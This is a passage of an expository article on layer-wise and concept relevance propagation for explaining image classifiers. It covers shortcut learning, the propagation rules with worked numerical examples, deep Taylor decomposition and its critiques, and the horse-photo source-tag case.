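# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Concept Relevance Propagation: Attributing a Classifier's Predictions to Sub-strategies

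## Classifiers, shortcuts and prediction strategies

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a neural network's output. It takes the score the network gives to a class, such as "horse", and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel of the input image has a share. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) extends LRP by following only the part of the score that passes through chosen components inside the network. Research groups based mainly in Berlin published LRP in 2015 and CRP in 2022. Both methods belong to explainable AI, the field that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. People use them to audit image classifiers by checking whether correct answers are based on the right parts of the image, and whether the classifier has more than one way of reaching them.

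### How an image classifier computes a score

An image classifier is a function that turns pixel values into one number per class. In a neural network, the function consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each output by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. If aᵢ is the output of neuron i, wᵢⱼ the weight on the connection from neuron i to neuron j, and bⱼ the bias of neuron j, then

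zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ

zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

aⱼ = max(0, zⱼ)

The last line is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its result, aⱼ, is the neuron's activation. Without a non-linear step like this, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The term zᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron i contributed to neuron j on this image, and LRP divides the score in proportion to these contributions.

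The final layer outputs the class scores, or logits. A further function usually turns them into probabilities, but relevance propagation starts from the score itself. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled images so that the correct class tends to score highest. Nobody decides what the neurons in the middle layers should respond to. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical progression from edges through corners and rectangles to boxes and finally cars, in networks that may have eight layers or more than a hundred.

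Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position of its input. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, so the layer's output has two axes for position and a third for the channel. Since the same weights produce every value in a channel, the channel responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs, which makes the channel a natural unit for explanation. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, assume for simplicity that each channel corresponds to exactly one concept, meaning a pattern that a person can name, such as "fur". This assumption is often only roughly true.

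### Why test accuracy cannot show which features a classifier uses

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training. Two classifiers can agree on every image in that set and still use different features. Lapuschkin and colleagues grant that a large enough test would in theory separate them, but point out that an image has far too many possible variations to try and that real test sets are often small and unrepresentative. The test images also commonly come from the same collection as the training images, so they often contain the same accidental correlations. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that accuracy then overestimates how well the classifier will do elsewhere.

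The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that belonged to a Mr von Osten in Berlin. By 1904 Hans had a reputation for reading, counting and doing sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing him on each task both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, and 29 of 31 when they repeated the sums with the total known.

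Tests with blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. Smaller blinders, which von Osten preferred, had left 39 of 108 trials undecided because the horse might have looked around the edge. Several observers concluded from imperfect trials like these that he needed no visual signal.

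More trials with a questioner who knew the answers would have seemed to confirm the horse's ability. An ordinary test set similarly fails to reveal that a classifier relies on a cue if the cue is present throughout the data. Lapuschkin and colleagues use "Clever Hans" for classifiers that rely on a spurious correlation, such as one that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. A shortcut, the other common term, is a feature that correlates with the label in the data but is not what the task is about.

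Masking parts of medical images is a close parallel to the blinders. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays with different regions blacked out. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. For effusion (fluid around the lungs), networks trained and tested with the same masking reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93, including the network whose images had a black box over the lungs. Signs of disease visible outside the box are unlikely to explain this, because a radiology resident who looked at images with the relevant region removed found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. On X-rays from another collection, the networks trained on images without lungs fell to AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63 across five conditions. Networks trained on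 whole images also did worse there, so the loss of shortcuts probably accounts for only part of the drop.

The problem also occurs in audio. Jouaiti and Ma (2026) found in *All I Hear is Noise?* that a classifier for the speech disorder dysarthria did slightly better on the silent stretches of recordings than on the full recordings.

### Attribution and sensitivity

Masking works well when someone already suspects a region. Explanation methods aim to find the relevant features without a prior suspicion, and they fall into two easily confused families. Attribution measures how much each feature contributed to the network's score, while sensitivity analysis measures how the score would change if the feature changed slightly.

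A linear classifier shows the difference between attribution and sensitivity analysis. Let its score be f(x) = Σₚ xₚwₚ, where xₚ is the strength of feature p in the image and wₚ is its weight. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) defines the attribution of feature p as the term it adds to the sum, xₚwₚ. Sensitivity analysis gives wₚ², or |wₚ| in some variants, neither of which depends on the image. Suppose one feature has weight 5 but is absent (x = 0), and another has weight 1 and strength 3, so the score is 3. Attribution assigns 0 to the absent feature and 3 to the present one, while sensitivity analysis assigns them 25 and 1, which reverses their order of importance.

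In a deep network the slopes do depend on the image, but sensitivity and attribution still differ in a similar way. Samek and colleagues compare the two on a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity is high over parts of the empty street, because motorbike-like shapes placed there would raise the scooter score. LRP marks the scooter-like structures in the picture. Someone who wants to know whether a source tag produced this "horse" score therefore needs attribution. An auditor may also reasonably ask what could raise the score in images that lack the tag. Sensitivity is relevant to that question, though it strictly covers only very small changes.

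Attribution assigns each pixel or neuron a share of the class score, called its relevance and written Rₚ for pixel p. Relevance can be negative, which indicates evidence against the class. LRP aims for conservation, which for pixels means Σₚ Rₚ = f(x). Conservation is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it constrains the explanation only weakly, since a method that gave the entire score to one arbitrary pixel would also satisfy it. Samek and colleagues make the same point and ask for further criteria. In LRP, how the score is divided depends mostly on the rules for passing relevance backwards.

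### What a single heatmap leaves open

A heatmap displays the relevance of every pixel as an image. The viewer can see where the evidence for a prediction is, but has to guess which features there the classifier used.

Achtibat and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sorts faces into age groups. For three faces of very different ages, the heatmaps all concentrate on the eyes. Using CRP and reference examples (dataset images chosen to show what a channel encodes), they found different evidence for each prediction. For ages 3 to 7, it was large irises and round eyes. For ages 25 to 32, it was a more visible white of the eye and more prominent eyebrows. For the group over 60, it was heavy wrinkles around the eyes and on the eyelids, pronounced tear sacs and a large nose. People named these patterns by looking at example images, so the names are interpretations, but the evidence clearly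 differs between the three predictions in ways the heatmaps don't show.

The heatmap for a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, is strongest on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe. A viewer cannot tell from it whether colour or shape mattered, or how much the head mattered compared with the plumage. Achtibat and colleagues added up relevance by channel and found that the most relevant feature was a dotted texture on the bird's body.

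Part of the reason is that an ordinary heatmap shows only the total relevance of each pixel. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) write that if several concepts contribute through the same pixel, then under reasonable assumptions the pixel's relevance is a sum over them, Rₚ = Σₖ Rₚₖ, where Rₚₖ is the joint contribution of pixel p and concept k. A relevance of 5 at the corner of an eye might be 3 from the iris and 2 from the eyelid, or 7 from wrinkles and −2 from something that is evidence against the class.

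A heatmap can highlight the right region without showing an auditor whether the classifier uses the right feature of it. Sourget and colleagues found an example in networks that detect glaucoma from photographs of the back of the eye. Their explanation method, SHAP, highlighted the optic disc, where a clinician would look. But clinicians use the ratio of the cup (the hollow in the middle of the disc) to the whole disc, and disc size alone is not an indicator. When the experimenters enlarged the masks for only the healthy or only the glaucoma images, the AUC changed, and for a network trained on the disc region alone it reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. So the network may well have used disc size, and the heatmap would have highlighted the disc either way.

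A larger study suggests that this problem is more than occasional. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly heatmaps concentrated on the chest, for two networks and X-rays from three hospital sources. At the training hospital, this measure separated correct from false positive findings with an AUC of 0.484 for one network and 0.524 for the other, close to chance. The class score's distance from the decision threshold did better, at 0.646 and 0.660. Adding the heatmap measure to a detector that already used the networks' confidence never improved it by more than 0.011. The study used Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, so it is not direct evidence about LRP, but it does count against trusting a prediction because the highlighted area is anatomically sensible.

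### Three working definitions of a sub-strategy

One heatmap can hide several kinds of evidence, and splitting it into parts can reveal them. A sub-strategy is one of several distinct patterns of evidence that a classifier uses to predict the same class. This definition doesn't specify what the parts are, and researchers have defined them in three ways.

One approach treats a sub-strategy as a cluster of predictions with similar explanations. Lapuschkin and colleagues compute heatmaps for many images of a class and group similar heatmaps together. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) group predictions by the relevance of each channel instead of each pixel, and find separate clusters for different types of hen and for polar bears in different habitats.

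CRP lets us define a sub-strategy as a set of channels together with the relevance that flows through them. The Northern Flicker prediction then divides into channels for dots, a red spot, black eyes and so on, all active in one photograph.

Chormai and colleagues define sub-strategies as subspaces of a layer's activation space. At one position, the activations of a layer with D neurons can be treated as a point in a D-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and several directions together span a subspace. They use subspaces because a single neuron's role is often hard to identify, while meaningful concepts tend to be recoverable from combinations of neurons. For the class "basketball" in VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, they extract four subspaces that correspond roughly to the court, the outfits, the faces and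 the ball.

These definitions can identify different things. Clustering sorts images, while channels and subspaces divide the evidence within each image, so a photograph of a basketball game might belong to one cluster and draw on all four subspaces. Clusters of heatmaps are also ambiguous because heatmaps are. Two faces in the same age group could land in the same cluster even if one was classified by its wrinkles and the other by its eyelids, and a single cue that appears in different positions can produce two clusters.

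Analysing channels individually can also give different results from grouping them into subspaces. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that all respond to buttons or keys, and found that their relevance differed between classes. In images of remote controls, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for the class and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance; for laptops the pattern was nearly the opposite. Whether these channels represent one sub-strategy ("buttons") or several depends on whether one groups them by what activates them or by how the network uses them.

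Many ways of dividing a layer into parts conserve relevance. Chormai and colleagues obtain their subspaces by rotating a layer's activations into new coordinates and back again, which leaves the class score unchanged. Any rotation would do the same, and the relevance of the resulting parts would still add up to the same total. A method therefore needs a further criterion for choosing the parts, such as keeping the network's own channels, as CRP does, or searching for the subspaces that carry the most relevance.

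## How relevance is passed back through a network

Each step of LRP's backward pass divides the relevance Rⱼ of neuron j among the neurons that feed into it. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) defined the method by a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy, and proposed several of them.

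### Messages between neurons

The amount of relevance that neuron j passes back to neuron i is a message, written Rᵢ←ⱼ. The messages leaving neuron j must add up to its relevance, and the relevance of neuron i is the sum of the messages that reach it from the layer above:

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

These two equations imply that relevance is conserved. The sum of all messages between two layers equals both the upper layer's total relevance, grouping the messages by sender, and the lower layer's total, grouping them by receiver. The total relevance therefore equals the class score f(x) in every layer.

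The equations leave the size of each message open. Bach and colleagues settle it by looking at what happened in the forward pass, when neuron i contributed zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to the sum zⱼ. Relevance goes back in the same proportions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

This is the basic rule, also known as LRP-0. If neuron i's contribution has the opposite sign to the overall sum, the message i receives has the opposite sign to Rⱼ. The ReLU needs no rule of its own, since it affects how much relevance neuron j has but not the proportions in which j passes it on.

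A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is small enough to work by hand:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − 0.5x₂)

f = 2h₁ − h₂

For the input (1, 2), the hidden neurons have activations h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and the score is 6 − 1 = 5. The relevance of each hidden neuron is its contribution to the score, which is 6 for h₁ and −1 for h₂. The neuron h₁ received 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so it passes back 2 to x₁ and 4 to x₂. The neuron h₂ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so it passes back −2 to x₁ and +1 to x₂. The relevance of x₁ is therefore 2 − 2 = 0 and that of x₂ is 4 + 1 = 5, which add up to the score.

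A bias bⱼ contributes to zⱼ but does not come from an input neuron, so the messages from neuron j sum to Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ) instead of Rⱼ. For example, if a neuron has contributions of 1 and 2, a bias of 1, and relevance 4, its inputs get 1 and 2, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. If the bias is −1 and the relevance is 2, the inputs again get 1 and 2, which is more than the neuron had. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the difference over the inputs where exact conservation matters. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, instead treat a bias as an extra input with the constant value 1. This conserves the total relevance, but the part of the score assigned to biases does not appear in the heatmap.

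### The basic rule equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network the basic rule gives the same result as a much simpler calculation, which multiplies each input by the slope of the score with respect to that input. To see why, suppose that every neuron j in some layer has relevance Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ = ∂f/∂aⱼ is the slope of the score with respect to its activation. This holds at the output, where the relevance is f and the slope is 1. An active ReLU neuron has aⱼ = zⱼ, so Rⱼ/zⱼ = gⱼ, and the layer below gets

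Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ (Rⱼ/zⱼ) = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ = aᵢ ∂f/∂aᵢ

Inactive neurons have no relevance to pass on. The same relation therefore holds in the next layer down, and eventually at the pixels. In the example, both hidden neurons are active, so near the input (1, 2) the score is 2(x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 2.5x₂. The gradient is (0, 2.5), and multiplying it by the input gives (0, 5) again.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that classifies attribution methods by their mathematical assumptions, states this equivalence only for networks without biases. The derivation above also holds for networks with biases, as long as zⱼ includes the bias, as it does in Bach and colleagues' formula. The two calculations then still agree, but neither adds up to the score.

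Because of this equivalence, a feature with zero relevance can still affect the score. In the example, x₁ has zero relevance, but setting it to 0 gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, which lowers the score from 5 to 4. The effects of x₁ through h₁ and h₂ cancel exactly while both neurons are active. Below x₁ = 0.5, h₂ is inactive and the score begins to drop. An alternative is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added. If a value of zero represents an absent feature, the Shapley values are 0.5 for x₁ and 4.5 for x₂.

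The basic rule is also unstable at such switching points. When x₂ is 2, the score is 5 on both sides of x₁ = 0.5, but the relevance of x₁ jumps from 0 just above that point to 1 just below it. Deep networks have a great many switching points. On VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri found that a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the basic rule's heatmap by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules they tested.

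### Rules that change the proportions

Most of the other rules keep the messages and change only the proportions. These changes address small denominators, the balance of positive and negative evidence, or the special properties of pixels.

The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Without the stabiliser ε, a neuron with contributions of 100 and −99.9 would pass back 1,000 times its relevance to one input and −999 times to the other. The stabiliser prevents this, but it absorbs some relevance. With an exaggerated ε of 1, the example gives about 0.42 for x₁ and 2.92 for x₂, so a third of the score is lost. Neurons with small sums lose the largest fraction. h₂, whose sum is 1, loses half of its relevance, while h₁, whose sum is 3, loses a quarter. A large ε therefore filters weakly activated neurons out of the explanation.

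The positive-only rule, usually written z⁺ or "z-plus", ignores every negative contribution:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is zᵢⱼ if that is positive and zero otherwise. The rule avoids large cancelling terms, and a positive score produces no negative relevance. In the example, h₁ receives the whole score and passes it back in the ratio 1 to 2, which gives about 1.67 and 3.33. The rule is continuous at the switching point, where it gives 1 and 4 on both sides. The drawback is that the explanation omits h₂, although h₂ lowered the score.

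The gamma rule lies between the basic and positive-only rules. It strengthens positive weights by a factor that the user chooses:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

This rule is the same as the basic rule when γ = 0 and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. With γ = 1, the contributions to the score in the example become 12 and −1, so h₁ receives relevance 5 × 12/11 ≈ 5.45 and h₂ receives about −0.45. The relevance of h₁ splits into about 1.82 for x₁ and 3.64 for x₂. The relevance of h₂ splits in the proportions 4 to −1, giving about −0.61 to x₁ and +0.15 to x₂. The totals are about 1.21 for x₁ and 3.79 for x₂.

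The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user weight them:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1, so a β of −1 in their paper is a β of 1 here. Samek and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 produce sharp heatmaps that still show contradicting evidence. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule.

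This rule conserves relevance only if every neuron has both positive and negative contributions, an assumption that Gibaru and Nyiri say the literature leaves implicit. When a neuron has no negative contributions, implementations drop the second term, so the neuron passes back α times its relevance. In the example, h₁ has no negative contributions and a relevance of 10. With α = 2 and β = 1, it passes back 20, and x₁ and x₂ receive −3.33 and 18.33, which sum to 15 instead of 5. Gibaru and Nyiri repair the rule by giving all of a neuron's relevance to its positive contributions when it has no negative ones, and vice versa. This restores the total, with −6.67 for x₁ and 11.67 for x₂, but such large values of opposite sign still hardly seem a sensible account of a score of 5.

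At the first layer the inputs are pixel values, for which zero has no special meaning. Under the basic rule a pixel coded as 0 never has any relevance, even if the classifier depends on that pixel being dark. The bounded-input rule, written zᴮ, measures each pixel against the lowest and highest values it could take, lᵢ and uᵢ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − uᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σᵢ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − uᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

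A pixel with a positive weight contributes in proportion to its distance above the minimum pixel value, and one with a negative weight contributes in proportion to its distance below the maximum. Every term in the fraction is therefore zero or positive.

The table collects the results for the example. "Mixed" means the basic rule for the score and the positive-only rule for the hidden neurons.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
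|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, or gradient times input | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 0.42 | 2.92 | 3.33 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.21 | 3.79 | 5 |
| Positive-only | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta (2, 1), second term dropped | −3.33 | 18.33 | 15 |
| Alpha-beta (2, 1), repaired | −6.67 | 11.67 | 5 |
| Mixed | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Setting x₁ alone to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting x₂ alone to zero lowers it by 5. No row matches both numbers, and no rule that conserves relevance could, because the two drops sum to 6.

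### Assigning rules to the layers of VGG-16

A composite uses different rules in different parts of a network. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every neuron takes input from the whole layer before it. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe two families of composites. Kohlbrenner and others proposed one in 2020, with the basic rule for fully connected layers and the positive-only rule for convolutional layers. The other comes from a 2019 overview by Montavon and others, and combines the basic, epsilon and gamma rules. On VGG-16, the usual arrangements look like this:

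| Part of VGG-16 | Two-rule composite | Graded composite |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | Basic, or epsilon with a small ε | Basic |
| Upper convolutional layers | Positive-only | Epsilon |
| Lower convolutional layers | Positive-only | Gamma |
| First convolutional layer | Bounded-input | Bounded-input |

Negative contributions matter most near the output. A neuron that responds to fur may raise the scores for both "cat" and "dog", and the evidence against one of them separates the two explanations. The positive-only rule discards that evidence. According to Sixt and Landgraf, heatmaps made with this rule in every layer hardly change when a different class is explained, and using the basic rule in the fully connected layers largely fixes this. Composites tend to use smoother rules in the lower layers, where the instability of the gradient is the greater problem. Using the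 basic rule near the output is only a partial fix, because a long run of positive-only layers converges towards a fixed pattern that the upper layers can only rescale region by region.

People choose one composite over another mostly for practical reasons. Sixt and Landgraf quote the 2019 overview as advising users to inspect their network's layers and to ask people what kind of explanation they find most understandable. An explanation that is easier to understand isn't necessarily closer to what the network computes, so an auditor who follows this advice still has to justify the choice of composite.

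### Pooling, batch normalisation and skip connections

The rules apply directly to any layer that computes a weighted sum and then a fixed function of it. Average pooling, which replaces a patch of activations with their mean, is a weighted sum. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in a patch, so all the relevance goes to that one. When a different activation becomes the largest, the relevance moves to that one, and the heatmap may change abruptly under every rule.

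Batch normalisation rescales each channel using statistics from the training data. Once training is over, the statistics are constants. If a channel has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training has produced a scale s and a shift t, the layer computes

y = s(z − μ)/σ + t

This is a linear function of z, so one can merge it into the convolution before it by multiplying the convolution's weights by s/σ and changing its bias from b to s(b − μ)/σ + t. The network still computes the same scores, and the backward pass goes through one fewer layer.

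Merging can change the heatmap considerably. Suppose a neuron computes z = x₁ − x₂ and the normalisation multiplies z by −1. For the input (1, 2), z is −1 and the output is 1. If the positive-only rule is applied to the two steps separately, it passes the relevance back to z and then to x₁, the only positive contribution to z. After merging, the neuron computes x₂ − x₁, and the same rule gives all the relevance to x₂. The merged version gives the sensible result because x₂ raised the output. Normalisation that depends on the current image's activations, which some older networks use, cannot be merged exactly in this way. Bach and colleagues propose a linear approximation for it.

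A skip connection carries a layer's activations past one or more layers and adds them to the result. This addition is a weighted sum with both weights equal to 1, so relevance is divided between the two branches in proportion to their contributions. A neuron at the start of the skip receives the sum of the relevance passed back along both routes. Gibaru and Nyiri use a small network in which an input of −2 feeds the output directly and also through a hidden neuron. The direct connection contributes −2 to an output of 6, and the hidden neuron contributes 8. Under the basic rule, half of that 8 goes back to the same input, giving it a total relevance of 4 − 2 = 2. This again equals gradient times input, because the slope with respect to that input is −1 along the active connections. A rule that kept only positive contributions would pass no relevance back along the skip connection here.

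### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules so far rest on plausibility and on the look of the resulting heatmaps. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to derive them from the function that the network computes. They start from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by its value and slopes at that point. If one chooses a root point x̃, where f(x̃) = 0, the approximation is

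f(x) ≈ Σₚ ∂f/∂xₚ(x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ)

Each term of the sum can serve as the relevance of one pixel. For a photograph of a building with trees and sky, Montavon and colleagues imagine the root point for the class "building" as the same photograph with only the building blurred out. The two images then differ only in the building's pixels, so the trees and sky get no relevance.

Finding such a point for a whole network is difficult. A search may be slow or fail, and Bach and colleagues note that the nearest root can look identical to the original image, in which case the differences explain nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this by expanding one neuron at a time. It assumes that the relevance of each neuron is its activation times a positive constant, Rⱼ = cⱼaⱼ. Relevance is then itself a ReLU function of the layer below, and a root is easy to find by moving from the actual activations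 in some direction v until neuron j reaches zero. The expansion at that root gives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = wᵢⱼvᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ · Rⱼ

The direction of the search for a root determines the rule. Moving along the weight vector reaches the nearest root and gives shares proportional to wᵢⱼ², a rule for inputs that can take any value. Reducing only the inputs with positive weights gives the positive-only rule and keeps every activation at or above zero, as ReLU outputs must be. Moving each input towards its lowest or highest permitted pixel value, depending on the sign of its weight, gives the bounded-input rule.

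In the worked example, h₂ = 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ has one positive weight, on x₁. Reducing x₁ from 1 to 0.5 brings h₂ to zero, so the root is (0.5, 2). The expansion assigns 2 × 0.5 = 1 to x₁, which is all of h₂, and nothing to x₂, which did not change.

For a network with one hidden layer and no positive biases, Montavon and colleagues proved that these rules conserve relevance and never make it negative. They also trained such a network to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The pixel relevances from deep Taylor decomposition added up to the network's output, whereas a Taylor expansion of the whole network at a nearby root left a large part of that output unattributed.

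In deeper networks, the assumption about cⱼ must hold at every layer. Samek and colleagues argue that it holds approximately, because each neuron's c depends on that neuron's activation only through two nested sums over many others. Fraunhofer HHI, one of the groups that developed LRP, still presents Taylor decomposition as the method's theoretical justification on its page *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*.

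### Sixt and Landgraf's critique

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions within which the slopes are constant. A first-order expansion is exact inside a region and can be arbitrarily wrong outside it, so a valid root must lie in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge the area where a valid root can lie. This removes one of the method's main attractions, since it was supposed to escape the small, irregular regions that make a network's gradient noisy.

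They then consider how the roots may depend on the input. If a root stays the same while the activations change slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and root. With a root at zero, this is gradient times input, which the method was meant to improve on. If the root moves with the activations, the formula includes its rate of change as an extra term. The theory hardly restricts that term, so a suitable choice of it could produce any explanation.

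The rules used in practice fix their search directions, so they can't be made to produce an arbitrary heatmap. To test whether their roots are valid, Sixt and Landgraf computed them explicitly for a randomly initialised network with three layers of ten neurons, using 1,000 random inputs. For each rule tested, the network's slopes at some roots differed from its slopes at the input, so those roots lay in another region. Some roots also left the network's output unchanged, although removing the evidence for a prediction should change it. These counterexamples refute a general guarantee that the roots are valid, but we can't infer from one small untrained network how often such failures occur in a trained classifier. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

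The worked example shows how the assumption of a constant cⱼ can fail. Under the positive-only rule, h₁ has the entire score as its relevance. Near the input (1, 2) the score is 2.5x₂, so an exact expansion would give x₁ no relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition instead treats the relevance as 5/3 times h₁, with 5/3 held constant, and so assigns x₁ a third of the score. With only two hidden neurons, there is none of the averaging that Samek and colleagues rely on, so the error is probably larger than in a wide layer. But this approximation is why the positive-only rule differs from gradient times input. The rule's smoother heatmaps may still be more useful, though that doesn't follow from Taylor's theorem and would need to be tested.

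### A derivation from optimal transport

In November 2026 Gibaru and Nyiri published a different derivation, based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections. The flow entering at the output must equal the score, and the flow leaving each hidden neuron must equal the flow arriving there. Many flows meet these conditions, so the user supplies a reference ρᵢⱼ for every connection, computed from the forward pass. The method then looks for the flow whose proportions at each neuron are closest to those of the reference, as measured by relative entropy, which is zero only when the proportions are identical.

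Their theorem says that exactly one flow reaches the minimum, and that it is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = ρᵢⱼ / Σᵢ ρᵢⱼ · Rⱼ

Using the contributions zᵢⱼ as the reference gives the basic rule, and using only their positive parts gives the positive-only rule. A weighted mixture of the normalised positive and negative parts gives the alpha-beta rule. Each reference must have a non-zero sum at each neuron. References with mixed signs also need an extended definition of relative entropy that forces the signs to match.

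The minimum is always zero, because some conserving flow always has exactly the reference's proportions. The optimisation therefore never has to trade closeness against conservation, and the choice of reference determines the rule. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem neither singles out a reference nor guarantees faithfulness, which they measure separately. It does give a precise account of what the rules share, and it provides the repair to the alpha-beta rule. It also led them to a new method, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which compares the flow with the forward contributions connection by connection. In this method, closeness and conservation can conflict, so an iterative procedure finds the best compromise.

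Their experiments also illustrate how much the older results depend on ReLU. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative, the positive-only rule lost part of the score and the basic rule no longer equalled gradient times input. A version of the alpha-beta rule with separate weights for each neuron conserved the score and did best on their faithfulness test.

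### Relevance without influence

Sarpong and Commey point out that some LRP rules give relevance to an input that the function doesn't depend on, which violates a condition most people would take for granted. A slight change to the worked example shows this. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁) and f = h₁ − h₂. When the inputs are restricted to non-negative values, the score is x₂, so x₁ makes no difference. At (1, 2) the score is 2, and the basic rule correctly gives 0 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. The positive-only rule discards h₂, the neuron that cancels the effect of x₁, and so gives x₁ a third of the score.

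The two examples show opposite errors. The basic rule gave no relevance to a feature whose removal lowered the score by 1, while the positive-only rule gave a lot of relevance to a feature that had no effect on the score. In an audit, the first error could hide a shortcut and the second could suggest one that doesn't exist. Conservation holds in both cases, so checking it can't reveal either error.

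Sarpong and Commey conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to the choices used to produce it, and propose a checklist for reporting them. For LRP, the central choice is the propagation rule. If two heatmaps of the same prediction come from different composites, they may differ because of the composites rather than anything in the classifier. An auditor who finds relevance on a source tag therefore needs to record which rule each layer used, and to edit the tag out of the image to check whether the score depends on it.

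## Horse photographs: clustering heatmaps into strategies

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs, labelled with 20 kinds of object, that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse photographs come from the same online image library and have a small source tag at the bottom or bottom left. Nobody seems to have noticed this until Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, applied LRP to two classifiers that recognised horses about equally well.

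### Two classifiers, one source tag

One classifier was a neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, and then on PASCAL photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural type of model. It describes small patches of the image by their edge patterns, records how these descriptions differ from 256 typical ones, and computes a weighted sum of the results. It does this for eight areas (the whole image, three strips and four quadrants), so a pattern can have a different weight in each area.

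LRP can explain this model too, because the model's score is also a sum of contributions. Bach and colleagues divided the score among the terms, then divided each term's share among the patches that contributed to it, and spread each patch's share evenly over its pixels. The last step makes these heatmaps coarser than the neural network's.

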